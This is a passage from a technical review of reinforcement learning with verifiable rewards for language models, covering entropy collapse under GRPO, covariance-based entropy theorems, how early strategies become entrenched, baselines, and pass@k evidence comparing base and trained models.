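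The covariance also shrinks as the model becomes more certain. When the probabilities have sharpened to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, rewarding the most likely answer gives a covariance of 0.09, less than a third of its earlier value. This helps explain why entropy falls quickly at first and then more slowly, even if the model's most likely answers remain correct. Jin and colleagues' finding that GRPO narrows the gap in probability between correct and incorrect responses is consistent with this, since a narrower gap leaves less variation in probability for the advantages to covary with.

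### The check on Qwen2.5-7B

Cui and colleagues compared the policy-gradient theorem with a training run of Qwen2.5-7B. They used GRPO with on-policy updates, so clipping had no effect. They treated the prompt as the context and the whole response, rather than each token, as a single action. For each prompt, they computed the covariance across its group of responses, then averaged over the prompts in the batch.

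The covariance was large and positive early in training, while entropy was falling fast. It stayed positive throughout but settled at a lower level as the fall in entropy slowed. When the prompts were sorted into three groups by the model's accuracy, the covariance was highest for the easiest prompts and smallest for the hardest, as expected from the calibration argument. GRPO scales the advantages in every mixed group to the same standard deviation, so this difference is not simply due to rewards varying more on easy prompts.

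The comparison supports the direction of the effect but tests the formula only loosely. According to the paper's abstract, the covariance and the entropy changes match exactly, but according to its results section, the curves only have highly similar dynamics. As with the fit between accuracy and entropy, a resemblance between two curves that both level off is weak evidence.

The quantities in the comparison also differ from those in the theorem. If whole responses are the actions, the theorem describes the entropy of the distribution over whole responses, but the measured curve is the average entropy per token, which can be close to zero even when the responses vary. Cui and colleagues also divided each response's log-probability by its length, a step that is not part of the theorem. Some adjustment of this kind is hard to avoid, since longer responses would otherwise count as less probable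 simply because they are long. For example, a 400-token response with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token has a total probability of about 10⁻⁵².

The result by difficulty is more persuasive than the match between the curves because it does not depend on two quantities declining together over time. But it comes from one model on one type of task, and low accuracy is only a rough sign that the correct answer is improbable relative to the alternatives.

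### Weak correlations from step to step

In a more demanding comparison, reported in an appendix, Jin and colleagues repeated several training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and recorded the fall in entropy and the covariances from both theorems at each step. The runs used one update per batch, four updates per batch, four updates with only positive or only non-positive advantages, and their own method, which reweights positive advantages. If the theorems described the training well, steps with higher covariance should have had larger falls in entropy.

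The rank correlations between the covariances and the fall in entropy were generally small, and all the quantities fluctuated noticeably. Reusing old responses cannot explain the weak correlation in the run with one update per batch, because that run was on-policy, as the theorems assume.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the optimizer is responsible. The theorems assume plain gradient steps, in which each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which scales each weight's step using running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. If two weights have steady gradients of 0.001 and 1, AdamW moves them about the same distance, while plain gradient ascent would move the second a thousand times as far. The running averages also include gradients from earlier batches, so the entropy change at one step depends partly on advantages from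 previous steps. The covariance for the current batch does not capture either effect.

Comparing AdamW with plain gradient steps in otherwise identical runs would test this hypothesis. Measurement noise could also weaken the correlation. If entropy at each step is measured on a new batch of prompts, as in Cui and colleagues' runs, it differs between steps partly because the prompts differ. The covariance could then predict the overall decline but not the individual steps. Both papers' observations could be correct, since one compared the shapes of two curves and the other compared their values step by step.

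Hao and colleagues found similarly weak correlations but blame a different part of the calculation. They compared a covariance estimate that they attribute to Cui and colleagues with the true entropy change during standard GRPO training of three models, and found rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08. Hao and colleagues' own estimate, based on a related formula, had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72.

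In their view, the covariance estimate fails because it assumes that entropy is the same for all the prompts in a batch. The lemma compares a token's log-probability with the average in its own context, whereas the token-level score that Cui and colleagues use in their methods compares it with the average over the whole batch. Suppose the batch average is −0.30, and take the flatter context from earlier, in which one token has probability 0.3 and seven others have 0.1 each. The log-probability of the 0.3 token is −1.20, which is below the batch average, so the score predicts that rewarding it will raise entropy. But it is the most likely token in its own context, with a log-probability 0.77 above the average there, so the lemma correctly predicts that entropy will fall.

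The formula from Hao and colleagues avoids this error by using the entropy of each context. It also includes the effect of clipping and the difference between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. Like the original theorems, it assumes plain gradient steps. If Hao and colleagues used AdamW, as is usual, the optimizer cannot explain most of the weakness in the correlations, because an estimate that doesn't model AdamW performed far better. Their comparison is therefore evidence against Jin and colleagues' hypothesis as a full explanation, but with a rank correlation of about 0.7, the optimizer could still matter.

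The two papers tested slightly different things, so Hao and colleagues' explanation may not apply to Jin and colleagues' result. Still, the improved estimate suggests that the lemma's basic idea is sound and that much of the error comes from how researchers turn it into a measurement.

Xu and colleagues used a version of Hao and colleagues' formula to estimate the entropy change from each token in a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The estimated changes summed to a strongly negative value for the first 50 steps, when measured entropy dropped most, and then approached zero, with tokens that lower entropy consistently outweighing those that raise it. The size of each token's contribution is less certain because the two formulas weight tokens differently. For on-policy training, Hao and colleagues' weight includes a factor of 1 − p, whereas Xu and colleagues use (1 − p)². For a token with probability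 0.7, these factors are 0.3 and 0.09. In both formulas, the direction of the change depends on ln p + H.

### Models with shared weights

The assumption of one logit per token affects the two theorems more than the lemma. In any model with a softmax output, the entropy in a context depends only on the logits in that context. The lemma therefore holds to first order in a real language model if Δz is the actual change in the logits. In the theorems, Δz is calculated from the advantages in that context alone, which is possible only if no other context affects Δz.

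This calculation fails when contexts share weights. Suppose a model computes its logits by applying a weight matrix to features, a list of numbers representing the context. Updating the matrix after sampling a token in one context also changes the logits in every other context with overlapping features. If the token has probability 0.7 in the first context, rewarding it lowers entropy there. In a second context with similar features, where the same token has probability 0.1, the same update can raise entropy, even if no training response included that context.

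Most derivations published in 2026 keep the simpler assumption. Xu and colleagues state it explicitly and say that complex dependencies between tokens make an exact calculation intractable for a large model. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* proves its result for tabular policies and notes that the gradient term is much more complex for transformers, the networks behind current language models. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* also analyses one fixed context at a time.

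*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) drops the assumption. It expresses the change in log-probabilities in one context as a sum over all tokens in the training responses. Each term depends on the reward for the response and on a matrix, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, that measures how strongly an update for one token affects the outputs in another context. The paper splits the kernel into a part from the model's representations and a part from its gradients.

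The change in log-probability given by this formula can replace Δz in the entropy-change lemma, because a token's logit and its log-probability differ only by a constant within a context. The result is still minus a covariance, but it now includes the effects of updates in other contexts. Whether entropy falls in a given context then depends on whether the whole batch, weighted by the kernel, tends to raise the log-probabilities of tokens that are already probable there. A positive covariance between probability and advantage within that context no longer guarantees that entropy will fall.

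The derivation still assumes plain gradient steps, so it does not settle the question about AdamW. Policy entropy is an average over the contexts that the model's own responses pass through, and each update changes which contexts those are. Cui and colleagues apply the lemma to policy entropy by averaging over the contexts reached before the update, which is a further approximation. For example, if training shifts the model towards longer responses with more routine steps, average entropy can fall even if the distribution in every context stays the same.

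## How early success makes a strategy hard to displace

A model can learn only from the responses it samples, so a strategy that succeeds early gets a lead over strategies that might have worked better. Each reward makes the model use the strategy more often, which earns it more rewards. Other strategies appear in too few responses to earn many rewards. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) divides this loop into four steps. The model samples its more probable solutions more often, those solutions contribute more to the gradient, and the gap in probability widens. Eventually the probability of the rarer solutions falls far below 1/K, where K is the number of responses per group, and most groups contain none of them.

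A better strategy can still overtake the first one despite this loop, because it receives more reward per attempt. How long this takes depends on how often the model tries the better strategy, how well the first one works and how the algorithm turns rewards into updates.

### A model with two strategies

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, a language model has two strategies for a type of problem, each with its own logit. It uses a flawed strategy in 95% of attempts, which reaches the right answer 60% of the time, and a sound strategy in the other 5%, which does so 90% of the time. The sound strategy does better than the overall success rate of 61.5% and the flawed one does slightly worse, so training favours the sound one on average.

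The sound strategy must be sampled before it can be reinforced. When its share is 5%, a group of eight responses has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of containing no sound attempt, and the chance rises to 85% if the share drops to 2%. A group without a sound attempt cannot change the balance between the strategies, because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group. If all eight responses use the flawed strategy, the successes push its logit up exactly as far as the failures push it down. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about language models in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*: once a model is over-confident, it has fewer opportunities to discover and reinforce other correct paths.

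A small share also shrinks the gradient. Plain policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the strategy's probability, so the log-odds of the sound strategy move by

2η · p(1 − p) · 0.3

per update, where p is its share and 0.3 is the difference in success rates. At a share of 5% this comes to 0.0285η, about five times slower than the 0.15η at an even split.

The table shows both effects for several starting shares. The last two columns assume a learning rate of 0.1 and exact gradients, which average over everything the model could sample. Language models use learning rates on a different scale, so the counts are useful only for comparison with one another.

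| Starting share of sound strategy | Groups of 8 without it | Speed relative to an even split | Updates to reach 50%, plain policy gradient | Updates to reach 50%, natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 0.64 | 110 | 46 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.19 | 410 | 98 |
| 2% | 85% | 0.08 | 950 | 130 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.004 | 17,000 | 230 |

With exact gradients, the sound strategy always comes to dominate eventually. Under plain policy gradient, the time this takes is roughly inversely proportional to the strategy's starting share, so a training run of fixed length may end before it happens. Natural policy gradient removes the factor of p, the strategy's current share, from the update, so the time grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against the strategy. Natural policy gradient does not help with groups that contain no sound attempt.

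The reward signal can also disappear as the success rate rises. A correct response's advantage, which is √((1 − m)/m) in a group with pass rate m, falls to 0.82 at a pass rate of 0.6 and to zero when every response succeeds. In the example, only about 2% of groups are entirely correct. If the overall success rate were 95%, 66% of groups would be entirely correct, and a sound attempt in one of them would have zero advantage. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem in policies that have collapsed to a few strategies, whose groups can give weak or redundant learning signals even when some responses are correct.

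The same formula favours a new strategy on hard problems. Suppose a group contains one sound attempt, which succeeds, and seven flawed ones. The sound attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 if all seven flawed attempts fail, +0.77 if four of them succeed, which is close to the average in the example, and zero if all seven succeed. The first strategy is therefore hardest to displace on problems where it already scores well. This is consistent with a finding by Plyusov and colleagues (2026), cited by Lochab and colleagues, that easy prompts cause the strongest concentration. But even on a hard problem, the large advantage has no effect until the model samples the better strategy.

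### Worse alternatives strengthen the leader

In a model with only two strategies, the flawed one's share falls on average, so the model does not explain how that share reached 95%. Pretraining may have favoured the flawed strategy. Outcome-rewarded training can also increase its share if the language model starts with even worse strategies for it to replace.

Suppose the model uses the flawed strategy in 75% of attempts, the sound one in 5%, and in the other 20% makes a careless guess that is right 10% of the time. The overall success rate is now 51.5%, so the flawed strategy is above average. Under plain policy gradient, the flawed strategy's logit rises by 0.064η per update and the sound strategy's by 0.019η. The sound strategy's share falls, even though it is the best of the three and the gradient is exact.

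Almost all of the flawed strategy's gain, 0.062η of 0.064η, comes from the penalties on guessing. An update against guessing raises the other two logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the flawed strategy's logit rises fifteen times as much as the sound one's.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the starting point can matter. A policy chooses among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and is trained with exact gradients. When it starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it is close to the best policy after 100 updates. When it starts with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94 instead, it moves towards the second-best action while the best action's probability falls, and it takes more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action.

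For three actions with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃, when the policy is concentrated on the second-best action, the best action's logit grows faster only if

π(1) / π(3) ≥ (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

The right-hand side is 4 in this example, so the best action must be at least four times as probable as the worst. A smaller difference between the best and second-best rewards raises the threshold. A flawed strategy can therefore hold back a sound one for longer if it works nearly as well.

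Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this process self-trapping. They study a method that weights each term in the gradient according to its advantage multiplied by the action's surprisal, −ln p. In the limiting version, every term with a negative advantage disappears. Without the penalties on guessing, the sound strategy's logit in the illustration above rises by about 0.015η and the flawed one's by 0.0015η, so the order reverses. They prove that, in the limiting version, the best action always gains on the dominant one near a policy dominated by a suboptimal action, provided the best action has a minimum share of the remaining probability.

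That proof assumes exact gradients and a separate logit for each action. Mei and Osband construct a counterexample with shared weights in which their method can settle on a suboptimal policy. In tests on classifying handwritten digits with a shared network, however, the method still recovered from bad starts faster than plain policy gradient. Applying the idea to language models also carries a risk, because Jin and colleagues found that training on only the non-negative advantages left almost no entropy.

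Problems that require several decisions can take far longer. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs one in which the best action's logit in a given state keeps falling until training has made enough progress elsewhere. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains that exact softmax policy gradient converges slowly because the best action has a probability close to zero in some states. These worst-case constructions show that extreme delays are possible, but not how common they are.

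### Exact and sampled gradients

Mei and colleagues proved in 2020 that, with exact gradients, plain softmax policy gradient may be slow but eventually reaches the best policy from any starting point where every action has some probability. For a single decision, the shortfall in expected reward after t updates is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any time during training. If c is 0.5, this guarantees a shortfall of no more than 0.01 after 2,000 updates. If c is 0.05, the same guarantee takes 200,000 updates. Because this is an upper bound, actual training may be faster. When several actions tie for best, the bound depends on their combined probability, so it does not rule out the probability of some of them falling toward zero.

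Practical training estimates the gradient from samples, which makes permanent failure possible. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares training on exact gradients with training on sampled ones.

| | Plain policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | Reaches the best action, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/t | Reaches the best action exponentially fast |
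| Sampled gradient | Reaches the best action, in the sense that the probability of any remaining shortfall tends to zero | Can settle permanently on any action, including a bad one |

Natural policy gradient is faster with exact gradients because an action's low probability does not slow its updates, but this speed is a disadvantage when gradients are estimated from samples. All rewards in this analysis are positive and the algorithm subtracts no baseline from them, so every draw of an action raises its logit, however poor the action is. A run of identical draws can then make the alternatives so improbable that the model never samples them again.

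To measure this tendency, Mei, Dai and their co-authors define a committal rate, which describes how fast the combined probability of all other actions would shrink if the algorithm drew one action forever. If that probability shrinks as 1/t^α after t steps, the committal rate is α. Plain policy gradient has a rate of 1, and natural policy gradient has an infinite rate because the probability shrinks exponentially. If the rate is above 1 for any suboptimal action, the algorithm is not guaranteed to reach the best one.

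A short calculation shows why 1 is the dividing line. Suppose the model draws one action per update and the alternatives start with a combined probability of 1/2. If that probability falls to 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the chance of drawing no alternative in T updates is 1/(T + 1), which tends to zero as T grows. If the probability of the alternatives instead halves with each update, the model has a 29% chance of never drawing one again.

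Mei and colleagues also prove that an algorithm faces a trade-off unless it has outside information that distinguishes good actions from bad ones. It can either be certain of reaching the best action, at a rate no better than 1/t, or converge faster with some chance of failure. They regard PPO as a descendant of natural policy gradient and use the result to explain why runs with different random seeds can end differently. Using several independent runs reduces the risk of failure, because the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

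The assumptions limit what these theorems imply for language models. The proofs for a single decision assume that each action has its own logit, that there is a unique best action, and that rewards are fixed and observed without noise. With outcome rewards, the same strategy can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so its reward is noisy. The 2021 paper leaves open which of its conclusions still hold with such noise.

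### Baselines and commitment

GRPO also differs from that analysis in subtracting the group's mean reward. An amount subtracted from rewards before an update is called a baseline, and its size affects how readily a policy commits to one action. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, the adjusted rewards are 2 and 1, so drawing either action makes it more probable. They ran sampled natural policy gradient 100 times at each of three step sizes, for 200 steps per run. It settled on the worse action in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the smallest step size to the largest.

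Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 solves this problem, because drawing the worse action then lowers its probability. With three actions, the baseline may need to be higher. Chung and colleagues used rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the baseline that minimised the variance of the gradient could fall below 0.7. Drawing the second-best action then made it more likely, and they prove that the policy can settle on it permanently. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 always leads to the best action, even though the gradients are noisier.

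Another possible baseline, the policy's average reward, led to the best action in all 15 runs that Chung and colleagues plotted for the three-action problem, though sometimes slowly. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that this baseline lets sampled natural policy gradient reach the best policy when rewards are deterministic, and attributed the result to weaker commitment rather than lower variance.

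GRPO's group mean estimates the average reward and serves as a baseline, so results for algorithms without a baseline do not transfer to it directly. In the two-strategy model, a group of eight flawed attempts leaves the balance between the strategies unchanged under GRPO, whereas without a baseline any successes among them would strengthen the flawed strategy. Once worse alternatives have disappeared, a flawed strategy should therefore persist under GRPO mainly because the model rarely tries anything else. Chance can still hurt the sound strategy, because one sound attempt in ten fails, and that failure gets an advantage of −2.65 if the other seven responses in its group succeed.

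Chung and colleagues also tested baselines in a grid of four rooms. Two rooms next to the starting room contained goals worth 0.6 and 0.3, and the furthest room contained a goal worth 1. Lower baselines made the policy's entropy fall faster and often left the agent with a suboptimal route. When the baseline was set to 1 less than its minimum-variance value, the agent settled on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Higher baselines preserved more entropy and generally led to more reward, but the policy did not fully converge on the best route.

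Chung and colleagues trace the problem to sampling from the same policy that is being updated. They prove that natural policy gradient reaches the best action with any bounded baseline if a separate sampling policy keeps trying every action often enough and the algorithm corrects for the difference between the two policies. The sampling policy can become more deterministic over time, but the lowest probability it gives any action must shrink more slowly than 1/√t.

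A language model cannot try every possible response, but other models can give it unfamiliar starting points. Shen and colleagues included the opening of a smaller model's solution in a fifth of their training prompts, and the larger model had to finish it. Entropy stayed higher than under ordinary GRPO early in training, although the two levels eventually converged.

### Drift between equally successful strategies

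A model can also lose a strategy that works as well as the one it keeps. Lochab and colleagues prove that a policy maximizes the training objective whether it always gives the same correct solution or spreads its probability evenly over every correct solution. Once all responses are correct, the reward gradient is zero, so it cannot restore a solution the model has stopped using.

Sampling noise alone can shift a model toward one of two strategies that it uses equally often and that succeed at the same rate. Suppose a group of eight contains four attempts at each, and the only failure is an attempt at the second strategy. The first strategy's advantages add up to +1.51 and the second's to −1.51, so the update favours the first purely by luck. The next group may reverse the change, but nothing systematically restores the even balance. As one strategy becomes rare, fewer groups contain both,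 so there are fewer updates in which it could recover by chance.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) describes this drift with a Wright–Fisher equation, which population geneticists use to model how a gene variant can spread by chance. For two strategies, the variance of the change in share is proportional to p(1 − p)/B, where p is one strategy's share and B is the batch size. If neither strategy has an edge, each one's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting share, so a strategy that starts at 5% would take over in 5% of runs. Doubling the batch size halves the variance, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

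Lochab and colleagues find a systematic pull towards the more common solution as well. For two correct solutions with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio is

η · A⁺ · K · (π₁ − π₂)

where A⁺ is the advantage of a correct response. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find no such pull under GRPO, although they do find one under STaR, a method that trains a model on its own correct solutions.

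The two papers' results for GRPO differ because they assume different updates. Lochab and colleagues use plain policy gradient, in which a more probable solution gets a larger change in its logit. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use an update that changes log-probabilities according to advantage alone, as natural policy gradient does, so solutions with equal advantages keep the same ratio of probabilities.

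Plain and natural policy gradient can differ greatly in how much they favor the correct solution that starts out more likely. If two correct solutions start at 30% and 10%, and a wrong one at 60%, exact plain policy gradient raises the ratio between the correct solutions from 3:1 to 8:1 by the time the wrong one has fallen to 10%, and to 24:1 by the time it has fallen to 1%. Exact natural policy gradient keeps the ratio at 3:1. Neither calculation includes clipping, shared weights or AdamW, so it is unclear which better describes language model training.

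Lochab and colleagues tested their account on a small softmax policy with three correct outputs. When one correct output started out more likely than the others, GRPO concentrated the probability on it. When all outputs started equally likely, GRPO concentrated the probability on an arbitrary one of the three. This suggests that noise gave one output a small lead, and the pull towards the more common output then widened it.

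They describe the loss as irreversible once a solution's probability is far below 1/K, which is too strong for a language model. A softmax never reduces a probability exactly to zero, and the threshold applies to a single prompt. A strategy with a 0.1% share appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses. But if it applies to every problem in a batch of 4,096 responses, the size Cui and colleagues used, it will appear about four times per batch. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so a success on one can make the strategy more probable on the others.

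## Evidence that training fixes early strategies, sound or flawed

There is strong evidence that outcome-rewarded training concentrates a model on answers it already favoured, and some evidence that this narrowing extends to problems the model has never solved. It is much less certain that flawed strategies become fixed in the same way.

### The pass@k comparison with base models

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after outcome-rewarded training, drawing up to 1,024 responses per problem. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images, mostly using Qwen2.5 models. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the base model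 with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 50% to 90% and lowers it on another from 2% to 0.1%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 26% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the untrained model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the second.

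Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run over time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
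| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss of coverage (pass@256) was small beside the gain in accuracy, and most of it came late. By step 150 the model had made most of its accuracy gain on the test problems and lost less than a point of pass@256. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, using GRPO's step-150 figures, three had a slightly higher pass@256 on the test problems than the untrained model. A short run may therefore show no narrowing by this measure.

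The untrained models also solved nearly every problem that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a different untrained model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, only one of which the untrained model had not solved.

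Lucky guesses could inflate these counts. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest problems that remained. The untrained model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. Guessing does not explain the untrained model's wide coverage, but the samples are too small to show whether training made valid reasoning more or less common.

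To find out whether low entropy caused the narrowing, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution over tokens. On one test, this increased its entropy from 0.22 to 0.47 nats, about the level of the untrained model. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the untrained model's. They conclude that reduced entropy explains only part of the narrowing.

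That conclusion applies only to entropy at test time. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities for every token, so it adds variety in wording as readily as in method, and it cannot undo what the model learned while its entropy was low. The experiment does not show how much coverage the model would have kept if its entropy had stayed high during training.

### Which correct solutions gain probability

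Pass@k counts solved problems, so it does not show how training changes individual solutions. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) examined the solutions of a model they trained to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies every step. Because every rewarded proof is valid, any narrowing in this experiment happens among sound solutions.

The model made 32 attempts at each of 9,600 theorems. After GRPO training, it did better than the starting model when both had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when both had hundreds. For the first 800 theorems, He et al. ranked the attempts by their probability under the starting model, then checked whether training had raised the probability of each correct one. Training did this more often for correct proofs that were more probable to begin with, and almost never for the rarest ones.

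He and colleagues call this rank bias. They point out that GRPO's objective contains no preference for probable solutions, and suspect that the optimizer causes the bias. Plain policy gradient may be enough to explain it, since Lochab and colleagues derived a pull towards the more common solution from that alone. The measurement compares the model before and after training, so updates on later theorems could also have lowered the probability of some rare proofs.

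As a remedy, He and colleagues propose the unlikeliness reward, which reduces the reward for correct proofs that the model is already likely to produce. In a group of 32 attempts, a correct proof receives about 0.75 if it is the most probable and almost 1 if it is the least probable. Wrong proofs still receive nothing. The researchers also tried making several passes over each batch. They argue that the first pass pushes the probable proofs past the clipping limit, so later passes train on the rare ones.

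| Run | Passes per batch | KL multiple | Training theorems solved, of 9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | n/a | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO, more passes | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO, more passes | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

Adding the unlikeliness reward and a second pass raised GRPO's gain over the untrained model from 153 theorems to 358. All the modified runs also had a stronger KL penalty. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone stopped pass@k from deteriorating but did not raise it much above the starting model, so the penalty explains only part of the difference. With the unlikeliness reward and two passes, the number of distinct proofs fell at first and then recovered, while in the other runs it fell steadily.

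Jin and colleagues found that more updates per batch lowered both entropy and pass@64 in a Qwen model. This seems to conflict with the benefit of extra passes, but they split each batch into parts and used each part for one update, so no response received the repeated updates that He and colleagues' explanation depends on.

### Convergence on one format

Outsiders don't know what most open models were pretrained on, so it is hard to tell where a favoured strategy came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The training mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions with recognisable formats. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written as code in two different styles, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary prose. Choosing between a program and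 a prose argument is closer to choosing a strategy than to choosing words, though solutions in the same format can still use different methods.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K and rewarded only correct answers. The models quickly converged on one format. In the run they describe in most detail, a small model switched entirely to TinyGSM's format within the first pass over the training problems, which was also when accuracy rose most. Pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of the run.

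During reinforcement learning, models usually converge on the format that was most accurate beforehand, but one of two similar runs was an exception. Both small models started with more solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format than in the TinyGSM format, although TinyGSM was more accurate. In the first model, the initial shares were 62% and 28%, and TinyGSM became dominant. For the second model, Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. Its initial shares were similar, but it converged on OpenMathInstruct1. It ended with lower accuracy than the first model and got worse near the end of training.

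The first run is direct evidence that the most common early strategy does not always come to dominate. A strategy used in 28% of attempts appears in most groups of responses, so it has many chances to earn rewards. The second run is the clearest case here of a model settling on a worse strategy. This cannot happen in the two-strategy model with exact gradients, but real training adds sampling noise, shared weights and other kinds of output, and one pair of runs is not enough to tell which of these mattered.

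The result also depended on model size. One of the larger models converged on prose solutions, even though prose was initially its least common format and less accurate than TinyGSM. It ended up more accurate than the small model trained on the same mixture. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in prose. If so, a format's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how much it can improve.

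Training also reduced variation within a format. A small model pretrained only on TinyGSM mixed two styles of quotation mark in its code at the start of training and used only one by the end. The choice doesn't affect whether a program works, so reward alone doesn't favor either style.

### The spread to unsolved problems

Under GRPO, a problem that the model always fails contributes no reward gradient, so the model's behaviour on it should change only through training on other problems. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) used this to test whether a loss of diversity on other problems spreads to the ones the model always fails.

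Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, and counted how many problems each model had solved so far and how many different final answers it had given. For comparison, they drew the same number of responses from the original models, without further training. The models in training solved problems faster at first, but by the end they had solved fewer than the original models.

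During training, the models also gave fewer distinct answers to problems they had not yet solved. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation, meaning that as a model's answers become less varied on problems it can solve, they also become less varied on the rest. Such a transfer is plausible because the model uses the same weights for every problem.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Each count covers only the problems that model has not yet solved, so the two sets of problems differ. Final answers are also an imperfect sign of strategy, because arithmetic slips can lead one method to several answers, and several methods can lead to the same answer. The lower number of problems solved is stronger evidence of harmful narrowing than the count of wrong answers.

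Song and colleagues' remedies reward variety in final answers, which is practical because even a large sample contained fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average. The first remedy adds a bonus of 1/√N for an answer the model has given N times to the same problem. By itself, the bonus helped the models solve more training problems but did not reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it sent the models back to wrong answers too often. They then subtracted a constant from the bonus, which they call UCB-Con. With a constant of 0.5, the signal is positive for an answer seen fewer than four times and negative for one seen more than four times. A second method, Batch, penalises answers that recur within the current group.

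Averaged over three runs, both methods had better test results than GRPO for nearly every k up to 32. UCB-Con solved more training problems, while Batch kept more variety at the end of training. The table gives measurements from step 400 of the Qwen runs.

| Method | Entropy (nats) | Distinct answers in 8 attempts, solved problems | Distinct answers in 8 attempts, unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
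| GRPO | 0.095 | 2.28 | 4.81 |
| UCB-Con | 0.100 | 2.27 | 4.86 |
| Batch | 0.125 | 2.28 | 5.39 |

UCB-Con had almost the same entropy as GRPO and hardly more variety within a group, but it explored more over the whole run. A model can give a narrow range of answers at each step and still cover a wide range over the run if its answers change between steps. Entropy measured at a single step doesn't capture this kind of exploration.

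### Cases where training adds solutions

Some results conflict with this evidence. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on correctly labelled problems. Its pass@k was 4.6% to 16.6% higher than that of every model they compared it with, including the untrained one. Yue and colleagues tested a different trained version of the same base model and found that the untrained model overtook it as k increased. The range of k could explain part of the disagreement, since the curves in Yue and colleagues' tests often cross only after many attempts. Jin and colleagues' finding that GRPO raised pass@64 in mathematics by three points fits this explanation.

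In theorem proving, the gains extend to larger k. He et al. used the unlikeliness reward in a larger run on 11,000 theorems, and pass@128 on held-out theorems rose from 83.1% to 88.8%. The model developers' own version, trained with GRPO but without this reward, scored 87.5%, so rank bias does not always make a model worse at large k than it was before training.

Training on easy problems can also help with harder ones. After Zhao and colleagues trained their billion-parameter models on GSM8K, pass@64 on the 2022–2024 AIME problems improved, although accuracy on a single attempt barely changed. This reverses the usual pattern, in which training helps most when the model has few attempts.

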